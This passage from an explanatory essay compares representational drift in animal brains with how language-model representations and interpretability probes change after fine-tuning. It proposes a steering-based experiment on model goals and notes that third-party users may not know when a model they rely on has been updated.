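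Researchers could combine these methods to study goals, using a version of the test proposed for animals. They would train a model to pursue known goals in different situations, find the direction that separates those goals, and confirm that steering along it changes what the model pursues. After training the model further on something else, they would compare steering along the old direction with steering along a newly fitted one. They could also give the same prompts to an untouched copy of the original model, a control that is impossible in animal experiments.

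### How far the comparison with brains goes

The comparison between brains and artificial networks works best for the problem of decoding a changing code, because in both, information can survive a change that makes an old decoder useless.

The comparison is weaker for rates of change. Representational drift, by definition, occurs under stable behavior, whereas fine-tuning usually aims to change behavior. Duan measured how well probes worked after such training without requiring the models to behave as before. Some of the probe failures may therefore reflect learning, so the 43% figure is not comparable to the turnover of neurons in a mouse that has already learned its maze. The simulation by Braun and colleagues fits the definition of drift much better, but it used a tiny network and artificial noise.

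A mouse's neural representations can change overnight in its cage, but a language model's change only when someone updates the model. The developer therefore knows when to recheck a probe, but a company using another firm's model may not, because that firm can update it without notice.
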